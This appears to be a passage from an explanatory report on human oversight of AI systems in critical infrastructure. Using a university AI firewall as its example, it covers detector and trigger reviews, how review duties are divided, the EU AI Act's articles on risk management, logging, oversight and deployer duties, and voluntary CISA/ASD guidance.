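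If a trigger never fires, either the situation has not arisen or the detector does not work. If the situation should occur at random about six times a year, the chance of a year without it is e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent, so a detector that has not fired in a year is probably broken. If it should occur only once in five years, the chance is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, so a year without a firing is only weak evidence of a fault. The engineer can test the detector by creating the situation artificially.

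When staff bypass a trigger, the reviewers should ask why. The staff may have found a safer procedure or had too much work to follow the official one.

Every change needs a named owner and a written reason. The university's record might include these entries:

| Trigger | Last three months | What the reviewers found | Change | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine contacts an unfamiliar address. | 900 alerts, 3 of them useful | Most alerts came from one software update service. | Stop logging that service as unfamiliar. | Security officer | The service caused 870 alerts, and a check found all of them harmless. |
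| The firewall restores a block that a person removed. | Never fired | An update had renamed the rules, so the detector no longer recognised them. | Compare what the rules do, not their names. | Engineer | An artificial test produced no alert. |
| A proposed rule covers port 53. | Staff approved 14 rules in under five seconds each. | Technicians approved them unread during busy evenings. | Show what each rule would cut off, and add an evening technician. | Network manager | Nobody can check the traffic in five seconds. |

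The record should also state the assumption behind each trigger, so that reviewers can tell when it no longer holds. For example, Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights made more sense for a small fleet than for a large one. If a change weakens a safeguard, someone who won't save time or money from it should have to approve it. The engineer then runs the replay again, because an exception that removes 870 false alarms might also let a thief through.

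Manually written records tend to go out of date as the software changes. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that block the release of a new model until all required evidence is in place. The university could similarly block any software update whose thresholds differ from those in the trigger-response table.

### Who should review what, and when?

Research gives little guidance on how to divide this work. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found many proposals for monitoring and audit records, but fewer concrete ways to assign responsibility to people. They recommend selective human oversight because having experts check everything is expensive and tiring, but do not specify which cases people should review, who should review them or how to resolve disagreements.

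Another team might have chosen different studies. When two of the researchers read the full texts, their initial agreement on which to include was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their differences through discussion.

Assess-AI, one system in the review, monitors AI that reads medical images at several healthcare facilities, and it suggests a practical way to divide the work. A language model helps extract the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, software compares it with the AI's prediction, and clinical administrators look into the disagreements. This saves a lot of work, but it would miss cases where the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking a second radiologist to check a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

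For the firewall, the engineer could check every week that the detectors and data feeds work. The network manager could read a sample of decisions, including some that raised no alarm, during the monthly review. The whole group could repeat the hazard analysis once a year, and sooner after a near miss, a staff cut or a new version of the model.

If the wrapper uses a language model to judge the AI's output, the group should retest that model whenever its supplier updates it. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study by Bena and others in which such judges gave different verdicts when the researchers rearranged equivalent material.

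Many teams probably do much less than this. The review cites a study of 53,925 open-source projects in which tools for tracking experiments were far more common than tools for checking models after release. But many of these projects may never have gone into service, so the figures may not reflect practice at hospitals or power companies.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some of this work will soon be legally required in Europe. The EU AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses and AI in some regulated products. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the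 delay is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to help companies comply. They published one on quality management in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the university buys its firewall, the seller is the provider and the university is the deployer, but a university that builds its own may be both. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, not for the person who runs the process.

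The firewall might not count as a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but the Act's requirements for such systems are still a useful checklist. The four most relevant articles are Article 9 on risk management, Article 12 on records, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the duties of deployers.

| Article | Main duties | Who owes them | Does it require domain experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
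| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, by design where possible. Test before launch against limits set in advance, and keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life. | Provider | No, but the provider must consider what knowledge and training to expect from the deployer. |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. | Provider | No |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it safely. | Provider, which may leave some measures for the deployer to carry out | Only in operation, as the people who oversee the system |
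| 26 | Appoint competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support. Monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it may present a risk. | Deployer | Only in operation, and the Act asks for competence in oversight, not necessarily experience of the process. |

None of these articles requires a domain expert to help design the system or its wrapper. By the time the deployer appoints a competent overseer, the provider has already decided much of what that person can see and do. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this article does not give workers or their representatives a say in the system's design. The Act therefore permits the gap between experts and programmers that worried Leveson. But a provider that has never spoken to an operator may find it hard to show that it identified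 the foreseeable risks.

Cormack noted in his Jisc post that the draft Act aimed to manage risk, not to make particular outcomes impossible. The final version of Article 9 takes the same approach, requiring the remaining risk to be "acceptable". If the university wants an absolute rule that DNS replies must get through, it will have to write one itself.

The required logs may also leave out important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from poor oversight and confusion over who is responsible for what. In the Austin school bus case, a log of only the assistant's "No" would not show what the assistant had seen. The university's log should record both the answer and what was on the technician's screen.

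The Act's category of "serious incident" includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. It does not cover many other events that an organisation could learn from. An hour without DNS would probably not qualify, so the university would need its own reporting system for such events.

Providers also have a reason to plan revisions early. A change after launch can count as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider could avoid some uncertainty about whether a change counts by describing likely threshold changes in that assessment. Providers must also have a plan for monitoring the system after launch. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2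 September 2027.

### Guidance for critical infrastructure

CISA and ASD's ACSC give domain experts a larger role than the Act does, but their guidance is voluntary. They recommend that the body governing an AI system include specialists in the plant's equipment and networks, alongside AI experts and senior leaders, and that oversight cover design as well as operation. They also consider operators' expertise necessary for collecting good data, because rare safety problems are hard to capture.

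The guidance's fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes, and makes humans ultimately responsible for safety. Organisations should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and define a known good state that staff can restore from a backup. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

The agencies are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can become serious before an operator notices. They recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. They also want existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways the AI could fail and how staff can bypass or replace it. The wider guidance calls for thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.

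The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Newer models may do this less often, but a plant would still need to test them under its own conditions before relaxing the rule.

The agencies also recommend the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to consult domain experts and users when they assess AI risks. This gives the experts a role before launch but no right to change the design.

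Customers can make some of this advice binding through their contracts. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest requiring suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI could give improper advice, and letting customers control when to disable AI features. The university could also require the firewall's supplier to share its hazard analysis with the network manager, and to get the manager's approval of the replay and drill results before the firewall goes live.
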